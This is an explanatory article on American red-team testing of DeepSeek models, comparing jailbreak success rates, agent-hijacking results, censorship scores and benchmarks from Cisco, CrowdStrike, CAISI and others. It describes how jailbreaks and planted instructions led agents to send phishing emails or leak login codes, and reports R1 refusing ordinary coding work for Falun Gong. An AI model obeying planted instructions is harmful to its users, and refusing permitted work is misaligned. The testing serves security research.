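# American testing of DeepSeek's AI models: what the US government and private security firms found, how China responded, and what the results prove

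## What is DeepSeek, and what does it mean to red-team a rival state's model?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company, founded in 2023, that builds large language models and lets anyone download them. In 2025, several private security firms and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested those models by attacking them. The testers reported that the models were easy to push into answering harmful requests. Because the models were public, the testers did not need permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

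Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before giving its answer. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, and released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone modify a product and sell the result. A week later, American technology stocks fell. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, attributed the fall to investors' fear that if a Chinese upstart could match Silicon Valley using mostly second-rank chips, then Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued. Many commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", while others doubted that DeepSeek had spent as little as it claimed. The first private security tests of R1 appeared within days, at the height of that debate.

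DeepSeek released an update called R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August. Goldman (2025) noted in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* that V3.1 suited Chinese chips and undercut OpenAI on price. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek launched its V4 line with V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the much smaller V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash on 10 September 2026, and DeepSeek (2026) said it was phasing out V4-Pro too because V4.1-Flash outperformed it. The models behind the best-known test results are therefore more than a year old and have had several successors.

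### Open weights, and three ways to use the same model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek calls its models "open source", a stronger claim than the weights alone support, because outsiders can run a model without knowing what data it was trained on. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, part of a catalogue that grades how open AI models are, marks R1's pretraining data as undocumented. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company no points on any of its first ten questions, which cover where the training data came from and who produced it.

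The simplest way to use a DeepSeek model is through the company's own app or its API, the interface through which other software sends requests. Either way, every prompt goes to DeepSeek. Its privacy policy, which Stanford CRFM quotes at length, allows it to collect prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP addresses and device identifiers. Users can't inspect or turn off any filters DeepSeek applies to the service. DeepSeek also decides which model answers, so a tester using the API is testing whatever the company serves that day. Since 14 September 2026, for example, it has routed requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, and it will do so until it launches V4.1-Pro.

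Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on one's own servers instead. DeepSeek's page for V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, offers the files under the MIT License and lists the few commands needed to start a server. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up more than 500 gigabytes of memory. That is within reach of companies, universities and governments but not most individuals, although DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1 that need far less. Prompts stay on the operator's machines, so DeepSeek doesn't see them. There is also no filter around the model unless the operator installs one.

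A third-party host falls between these. It downloads the weights and sells access to the model. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1* page lists that model as a managed service running in an American data region. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus* page offers a slightly later version under NVIDIA's own trial terms, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. The host handles the prompts under its own terms and decides whether to add filters.

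This affects how to interpret the tests, because a worry about DeepSeek collecting chats applies only to people who use DeepSeek's own service. A weakness in the weights applies to everyone who uses the model, except where a filter catches it.

### The vocabulary of the tests

Suppose a school runs an AI tutor that must never write a pupil's essay. The school could train the model on examples until it declines such requests. Refusal behaviour trained into a model is called a model-level safeguard, and it is copied along with the model's weights. Or the school could run a second program that reads each reply and blocks anything resembling a finished essay. This is a system-level safeguard, one of the filters and monitors that a developer runs around a hosted model. It stays on the school's servers, so someone who copies the tutor's weights does not get it.

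A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For the tutor, it would be any prompt that gets it to write the essay.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out tasks for a user. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in data it reads, so that it acts against its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell the agent to reply with a soup recipe. The hijack succeeds if the agent sends the recipe. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a hijacking targets the user, who may never notice it. So a company could reasonably be unconcerned about jailbreaks by its own trusted staff but very worried about hijacking.

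Testers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack scenarios in which the attack worked. If 100 pupils try to trick the tutor and 20 get their essay, the ASR is 20%. The figure depends heavily on how many tries the tester allows. If each try independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20% and ten tries, that is 89%. Real requests differ in difficulty, which lowers this figure, but allowing more tries can still raise the ASR from 20% to something far higher even if nothing else changes. Two ASRs are comparable only if the testers used the same requests, attacks, number of tries and standard for success.

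### CAISI, the government's tester

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed at the time to share details of their models. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

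The following month, President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task that led to the DeepSeek tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the spread of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and any security holes or "malign foreign influence" that come with using an adversary's models.

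The centre that tests DeepSeek's models also works to promote the adoption of American ones. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the centre's newer name, assigns it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to help secure US "dominance" of international standards. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed among its focus areas an international environment that favours the adoption of American AI, and the tracking of US–China competition. These duties do not make any particular number wrong, but they give the centre an interest in the results, which a sceptic can reasonably take into account.

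The newer name resulted from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order the same day. The legal definition of the technology did not change, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Both of the centre's published DeepSeek evaluations predate the change.

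The centre is small for its remit. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the time, it had no permanent director, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It has continued to publish guidance documents, including a draft open for comment until February 2027. The centre may have tested later DeepSeek models without telling the public.

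### Testing without an invitation

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The phrase comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In most AI red-teaming, a developer attacks its own model or hires someone to do it. In rival-state red-teaming, the government or firms of one state attack AI models from a competing state. DeepSeek's case fits this definition, since CAISI belongs to the US government and Lutnick presented its 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The private firms had more ordinary commercial motives. Cisco, for example, sells security products.

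Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements that let CAISI test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But NIST's account of the DeepSeek evaluation mentions no agreement with the company.

Because DeepSeek did not invite the testing, CAISI could work only with what the company had already made public. It had no early versions, no inside view of the company's filters, and nobody at DeepSeek to ask about an odd result. But DeepSeek could not prepare a special version for the examiners or delay an embarrassing report, whereas a developer that cooperates voluntarily has at least some leverage to do so.

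Testers also had no agreed protocol, so they made every design choice themselves. One of the most important was which reference models to use for comparison. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 alongside three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Keeping benchmarks private is justified because the answers to public ones tend to leak into training data, but it also prevents DeepSeek from rerunning those tests.

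The third thing missing is a right of reply. NIST's release quotes Lutnick and nobody from DeepSeek. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and allow time for a fix, and DeepSeek's website lists an address for such reports. This custom suits open-weight models less well, because DeepSeek can release a better model but cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

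All this affects a test's evidential weight, which is how much the result should change the belief of someone who does not trust the tester. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers each think there is a 50% chance that a model's safeguards are weak, and both believe the tester would publish a damaging report on a weak model 90% of the time. The first reader believes the tester would publish such a report on a sound model 10% of the time, so a damaging report should make her 90% sure that the safeguards are weak. The second suspects that a rival government would do so 70% of the time, so the same report should make him only 56% sure. A Chinese official could hold the second view in good faith. More reports from the same tester would do little to change his mind, but a result he could reproduce on his own machines might, and with open weights he can at least try.

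### The tests by date

- **Late January 2025:** Cisco and other private security firms begin publishing jailbreak tests of R1.
- **30 September 2025:** CAISI publishes its evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1.
- **April 2026:** CAISI evaluates V4-Pro.

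## What did the private security firms test, and what did they find?

The best-known private test came out on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. Researchers from the American networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program against R1 and reported that the program succeeded on every harmful request they tried. Several other firms tested R1, or smaller models derived from it, between January and March. In November the security company CrowdStrike published a study of whether politically sensitive words in a prompt made R1 write worse code.

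### How Cisco tested R1

The researchers picked 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used a program to generate prompts meant to make the model comply with each one. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to 0, so that the same prompt should get the same reply each time. Software separated refusals from answers, and people then checked the jailbreaks. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50.

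Cisco counted a request as a success if any of the program's prompts worked, so a score of 100% means that all 50 requests eventually got through. R1 may still have refused some prompts, although Cisco's summary, that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", suggests otherwise.

Cisco did not say how many prompts its test took, but the same six researchers described a jailbreaking algorithm in a paper dated four days later. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also used 50 HarmBench requests at temperature 0 and reported a 100% success rate against DeepSeek. Its standard settings allow 240 prompts per request. If the Cisco test used those settings, a model that complied with only 1% of prompts, independently each time, would still have failed on about 91% of the requests. Prompts for the same request are not really independent because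 they resemble one another, but the 100% figure is best understood as what a persistent attacker can achieve. However, the team did not tune its prompts to DeepSeek's model, which anyone with the weights could have done.

Cisco did not say whether it used DeepSeek's API or a copy of the weights, so it is unclear whether a filter could have intervened. It also did not report how often R1 refused the 50 requests when they were asked plainly. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether R1 had refusal training that broke easily or hardly any.

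### What HarmBench contains

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built the *HarmBench* benchmark because researchers were measuring jailbreaks in incompatible ways. They counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work. Changing only the amount of text the target model could generate moved the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardizes that length, the list of requests and the software that judges the replies.

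The list has 510 "behaviours" that a public model should refuse. Of these, 110 involve images, and the other 400 are the text behaviours that Cisco cites. They fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Sabbaghi and colleagues sampled only from the 200 "standard" behaviours, which are short requests with no accompanying document. Copyright requests are a separate set, which would explain why Cisco says the benchmark has seven categories but the sample covered six.

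HarmBench's standard of harm came from American companies. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 merge the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which guided them in writing requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Few governments would dispute that most of these requests are harmful, but DeepSeek had no say in the list. Some of the requests are also not dangerous in practice, because a search engine would turn up the same material. A successful jailbreak in this benchmark is therefore good evidence that the model failed to refuse, but much weaker evidence that its answer could help anyone do harm.

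### The rates for each model

Cisco compared R1 with five American models, listed in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The paper by Sabbaghi and colleagues gives a rate for each of them. Its figures match those that reporters took from Cisco's chart for Llama (96%, according to Futurism) and Claude (36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*), but differ for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

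| Model | Developer | Weights | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% (Cisco) or 56% (Sabbaghi and colleagues) | 13 or 28 |

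*Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) also gave Cisco's figure for o1-preview as 26%. Neither publication explains the difference, which determines whether o1-preview or Claude did best. The difference may have arisen because the team used different settings. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried nine combinations of algorithm and settings on each closed model. Their rate for o1-preview ranged from 6% to 56%, and their rate for GPT-4o from 28% to 94%. They tried only one combination on DeepSeek because they lacked time and resources for more.

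R1 and Llama differ by only two of 50 requests, which could easily be chance, so the table alone cannot show that Chinese models are less safe than American ones. The gap between R1 and Claude is far too wide to be chance. The attack succeeded only 2% of the time against Cygnet, a hardened variant of Llama 3 with a strict safety filter.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its test gives little support for this, because it compared finished models and did not vary how they were trained. Llama 3.1 405B, which was not cheap to train, did almost as badly. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into teaching its model to refuse harmful requests.

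### The other early tests

Three firms published before Cisco. KELA, which tracks cybercriminals, released *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) on 27 January. On 30 January, HiddenLayer, which specialises in securing AI models, published its results, and Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. Enkrypt AI (2025) and Qualys (2025) released their results on the same day as Cisco, and Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* (2025) followed in March.

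| Firm | What it tested | Sample | Result | What the firm offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | R1 in DeepSeek's own chat interface | A handful of examples | No rate | AiFort, a platform for testing AI applications |
| HiddenLayer | R1, and the files in its public repository | Not given | No rate | A model scanner, attack detection and automated red-teaming |
| Unit 42 | A large distilled model with open weights | Seven scenarios | "High" bypass rates, no number | Palo Alto Networks' security products and an AI security assessment |
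| Enkrypt AI | R1, access not stated | Not given | 45% of harmful-content tests and 78% of insecure-code tests succeeded | An AI security and compliance platform |
| Qualys | A distilled model with 8 billion parameters and open weights | 891 questions, plus jailbreak tests | 61% of the questions and 58% of the jailbreak tests failed | TotalAI, the product that ran the test |
| Promptfoo | R1, access not stated | Over 1,600 probes in 39 categories | Average pass rate of 53.5% | A red-teaming tool, published as open source |

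Only KELA clearly tested the service the public was using. Its screenshots come from DeepSeek's chat interface, where any filter DeepSeek ran outside the model could have blocked harmful answers. KELA got them anyway, partly with jailbreaks from 2023 whose original versions no longer worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Either DeepSeek had no filter for such requests or the filter missed them.

Unit 42 and Qualys tested distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller existing models, such as Meta's Llama, on answers that R1 had written. The Qualys figures, which come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, are therefore mostly evidence about a small Llama with extra training. R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than eighty times as many. Unit 42 wrote that it had "no reason to believe" DeepSeek's web version would respond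 differently, but it did not check. Unit 42's distilled model did refuse a plain request for a phishing email, so it had at least some refusal training for the jailbreaks to bypass.

KELA, HiddenLayer and Unit 42 showed that DeepSeek's models could be jailbroken, but they did not measure how vulnerable the models were. In early 2025, nearly every model could be jailbroken. KELA nevertheless called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. Besides the old jailbreaks, its evidence included a request for the private details of senior OpenAI employees. GPT-4o refused, while DeepSeek's chatbot produced a table of names, salaries and phone numbers. KELA concluded that the details were apparently false, so the answer was as much a failure of accuracy as of security.

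More distinctively, HiddenLayer examined the risks to a company that hosted R1 itself. To load the model, the company had to let code from DeepSeek's repository run on its machines. HiddenLayer read that code and found nothing overtly malicious, but warned that DeepSeek could change it and that other people's modified copies might be malicious. It advised against using R1 in any live product, even a self-hosted one, until security researchers had studied it further.

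Enkrypt AI drew attention by reporting that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. Its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) also found smaller gaps between R1 and GPT-4o. R1 was 2.5 times as vulnerable on harmful content and 1.25 times as vulnerable on insecure code. On bias, 83% of the attacks on R1 succeeded, but it did about as well as GPT-4o and o1. R1's 45% attack success rate on harmful content implies roughly 4% for o1 and 18% for GPT-4o, so the size of the multiple depends mostly on which American model R1 is compared with.

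The examples Enkrypt AI published also suggest a low bar for success. Its press release said that R1 had drafted "a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations". But the blog in the full report describes how extremists recruit and promises "insights to counteract their influence". The dangerous chemistry example explains how mustard gas damages DNA, which is ordinary toxicology. The insecure code example is a program that stays in memory after it finishes, a technique that plenty of harmless DOS software used. The tests Enkrypt AI did not publish may well include worse examples, but without the sample size or the scoring rules, a reader can't tell how many of the 45% were serious.

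Promptfoo published the most detailed breakdown. R1 passed 93% of the tests on unauthorised contractual promises, 29% of those on weapons of mass destruction, and none in a set of well-known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. The average pass rate of 53.5% gives each of the 39 categories the same weight, so political opinions count as much as child exploitation. Subtracting that average from 100% doesn't give an attack success rate comparable to Cisco's, because many of the categories have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Promptfoo's page may not have been carefully edited, since it dates R1's release to both March 2024 and January 2025.

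AppSOC reported that DeepSeek failed 91% of jailbreak tests and 86% of prompt injection tests, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. Futurism reported that Adversa AI also found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak.

### What the firms had to gain

Nearly all these companies sell protection against the problem they reported. Cisco's report told businesses to use "third-party guardrails" and noted that its test method resembled the one in its own product, AI Defense. KELA ended its report by inviting readers to start a free trial. Enkrypt AI recommended guardrails, monitoring and continuous red-teaming, all of which it provides. The University of Pennsylvania's involvement does not make the Cisco test independent, because Sabbaghi did most of the work on the paper as an intern at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought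 the year before.

A firm in this position has much more reason to publish an alarming result than a reassuring one. Testing the most talked-about model in the world that week also offered publicity. The agreement among the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a firm that found R1 reasonably robust might never have written a report.

But Cisco sells guardrails, so it profits when any model looks weak, whatever its country of origin. It has since published poor results for American models too. In its 2026 test of 15 closed models, the success rate of its attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 73% when it continued the conversation over several turns. In its earlier test of eight open-weight models, the highest success rate was 93%, against a model from the French company Mistral, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

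Researchers who don't sell security products have also broken DeepSeek's safeguards. *Security Stress Test*, published by the non-profit FAR.AI in 2026, examined V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. One of its attacks reused a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded in every domain tested. This is stronger evidence of a real weakness than most of the 2025 reports provided, and it suggests that more than a year of new releases had not removed it.

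### CrowdStrike's test of political triggers

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published on 20 November 2025, CrowdStrike tested whether R1 writes worse code for an ordinary customer when the prompt mentions something the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike did not try to jailbreak the model. The victim of any resulting flaw would be the programmer, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice it.

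The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They sent each task with 121 versions of the opening instruction. Most versions included who the code was for or where the customer was, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Because a model's replies vary, they sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The customer details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

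CrowdStrike ran the full R1 from its raw weights so that any filter in DeepSeek's app or API would not affect the results. Another language model scored each reply from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the replies as a check, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike described R1 as a very capable coding model, and it wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the instruction. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" refers to relative increases of this kind. From the published figures, the relative increase in the Tibet example is 43%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

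The Tibet figure, taken alone, is only modestly beyond what chance could produce. Each version of the instruction produced 250 replies. If every reply had an independent 19% chance of being flawed, the rate in a batch would typically vary by about 2.5 percentage points, and the worst of 120 batches would probably have a rate near 25%. CrowdStrike's case is stronger if flaws rose consistently across many prompts that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It reported statistically significant effects for all of these, but it did not publish the rate for each version, which readers would need to check the claim.

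The refusals are more convincing evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike could also read the reasoning R1 produced before answering. In some cases this reasoning described the group as sensitive but still included a detailed plan for the code, and R1 then replied only that it could not help. Since no outside filter was running, this behaviour, which CrowdStrike called an "intrinsic kill switch", must come from the model's weights.

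CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to determine why the code got worse, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It pointed instead to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow these rules, the model may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may have made its code worse. Researchers call this kind of side effect, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover, emergent misalignment.

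This is plausible, but the study did not test it. CrowdStrike published baseline rates for its Western comparison models but did not show how much their code worsened when the same political words appeared. It acknowledged that other models might have similar biases with their own triggers. Like the other firms, CrowdStrike had something to sell, and the page ends with an offer to try its Falcon security platform. But its main advice was that companies should test a coding assistant in the setting where they plan to use it, which they can do without buying Falcon.

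## What did the US government's September 2025 evaluation find?

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after the first private tests. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously issued a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. The private firms had mostly tried jailbreaks. CAISI tried them too, but also tested agent hijacking, political censorship, and how well the models could write software, solve mathematics problems and hack computer systems. It also compared prices and counted downloads. NIST concluded that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evidence for the security claim is strong, with some qualifications, but the evidence on cost is much weaker.

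### The models and how CAISI ran them

CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, then the company's flagship; the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini; and the open-weight gpt-oss. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, so the other six presumably covered security and censorship. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, the same week, and Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested it.

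According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights and did not use the company's API. CAISI described the same approach in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights of that model, which is also Chinese and open-weight, from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to the Chinese developers' APIs. It warned that tests of those APIs could give different results, especially on security.

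The September figures are for DeepSeek's weights alone, without any filter the company may run around its own app. CAISI could not run GPT-5 or Opus 4 from downloaded weights because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release them.

NIST's headline figures usually came from whichever DeepSeek model did best, which was V3.1 on performance and R1-0528 on security. This favors DeepSeek, but it means that no customer can get all the headline scores from one model. V3.1 was newer and more capable than R1-0528, but less secure.

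### Agent hijacking

In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explained how CAISI tests for hijacking. The agent works with simulated tools, such as an email account, and the hijack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task that the tester planted in the data.

CAISI built its January tests on AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, and added harmful tasks of its own. In one, the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted source. In another, it sends a phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. NIST reported the same kinds of harm in September, with hijacked agents sending phishing emails, running malware and leaking login credentials, all in simulation. CAISI therefore probably used a later version of the January tests, although it may have changed the scenarios and attacks.

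On average, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on American frontier models (GPT-5 and Opus 4). This multiple doesn't show the actual rates. The American average must have been at most about 8%, since no rate can exceed 100%. But rates of 12% and 1% would give the same multiple as 96% and 8%, and a company choosing a model would react very differently to those two results.

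Press reports give some of the rates. V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong reported that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. Neither figure is for R1-0528, so neither can confirm the 12-fold difference. But if an agent obeys an attacker in between a third and a half of attempts, it is unsafe to let it read outside email unsupervised while it has access to anything valuable.

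CAISI made a much weaker claim for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, than for GPT-5 and Opus 4. It reported that gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, which suggests that it did not beat the best of them by much.

The low rates for the closed American models don't guarantee that those models would resist other attacks. In the January work, the strongest existing attack hijacked agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate also rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI repeated each attack 25 times. The average presumably rose no further because attacks on some tasks rarely worked, however often CAISI tried.

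NIST didn't state in its summary of the September evaluation whether CAISI tailored its attacks to each model, or how many attempts it made. If CAISI used only existing attacks, a determined attacker could probably push the American models' rates much higher. The gap with DeepSeek might then shrink, because DeepSeek's rates had less room to rise.

### Jailbreaking

CAISI tested jailbreaking by applying one common technique to overtly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gave ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, but NIST's own figures are safer to cite because its 94% falls outside the first range.

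The gap is too wide to come from small differences in scoring. Even Hartford, who called the evaluation a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, agreed that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with heavy safety training. He makes uncensored models, so he has little sympathy for refusal training.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests when jailbroken, whereas gpt-oss and the closed American models did not. Since gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, publishing the weights does not by itself explain why DeepSeek's models complied so much more often.

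However, the 8% figure covers only one well-known technique, and a developer can train a model to resist a technique it knows about. Cisco's more persistent attack succeeded much more often against older American models. The 8% is best treated as the risk from someone who copies a known technique, and a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. The figure is still useful, because most casual misuse probably involves copying.

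NIST's summary, like Cisco's report, does not give the share of requests that each model answered without any jailbreak, so it is unclear how much of the 94% was due to the jailbreak.

It is also unclear how useful the answers were. NIST wrote that R1-0528 "responded" to the requests, but a model can respond at length without helping an attacker. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 with and without jailbreaks and measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. Jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. If they had the same effect on R1-0528, the 94% figure would overstate how much help an attacker could get from it.

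### Censorship

CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in both English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. It scored the answers by how far they agreed with talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). CAISI defined this "CCP alignment score" in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The score is the average percentage of the CCP's talking points on a question that a model's answer agrees with.

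On this measure, V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong, while the American models scored 2–3%. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. V3.1's Chinese-language score fits that multiple, but in English the ratio is closer to two. Even in Chinese, V3.1 didn't go along with most of the talking points. By this test, at least, an English-speaking customer who asked it about Chinese politics would usually get an answer much like an American model's.

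CAISI ran the weights itself, so a filter at DeepSeek could not have produced these answers. The bias must come from the weights, as R1's refusals did in CrowdStrike's test.

However, the alignment score may miss refusals like those. It measures agreement with talking points, so a model that declined to discuss a sensitive subject would presumably score close to zero, unless CAISI treated refusals separately. The score also depends on someone deciding which narratives are inaccurate or misleading, which is much harder in a live foreign policy dispute than when an answer denies a documented event.

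The choice of questions also matters a great deal. CAISI later expanded its questions and talking points. When tested in Chinese, R1-0528 then aligned with about 26% of the talking points, though CAISI warned that the new scores are not directly comparable with the September ones. CAISI also described R1-0528, which NIST had called DeepSeek's most secure model, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have strengthened its refusal and political training together in the May update, but CAISI did not investigate this.

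### Performance, cost and adoption

NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every performance benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". In December, CAISI republished scores on eight of the benchmarks, along with scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

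| Benchmark | Subject | R1 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 26.7 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 16.7 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 25.4 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 82.7 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
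| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 72.6 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 75.0 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | 58.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

The "20%" is a relative figure. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 12 percentage points. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. But on MMLU-Pro the difference was about one point, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. The Commerce Secretary's statement that "American AI dominates" fits the hacking results much better than the rest. DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench Verified also more than doubled in the seven months between R1 and V3.1.

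The danger from a jailbroken model depends on both its willingness to help a hacker and its skill at hacking. A criminal who jailbroke V3.1 would have a willing assistant that was considerably worse at hacking than GPT-5. CAISI reasonably counted skill as a strength and willingness as a weakness, but it did not combine the two measures, so its evaluation doesn't show which model would have helped that criminal more.

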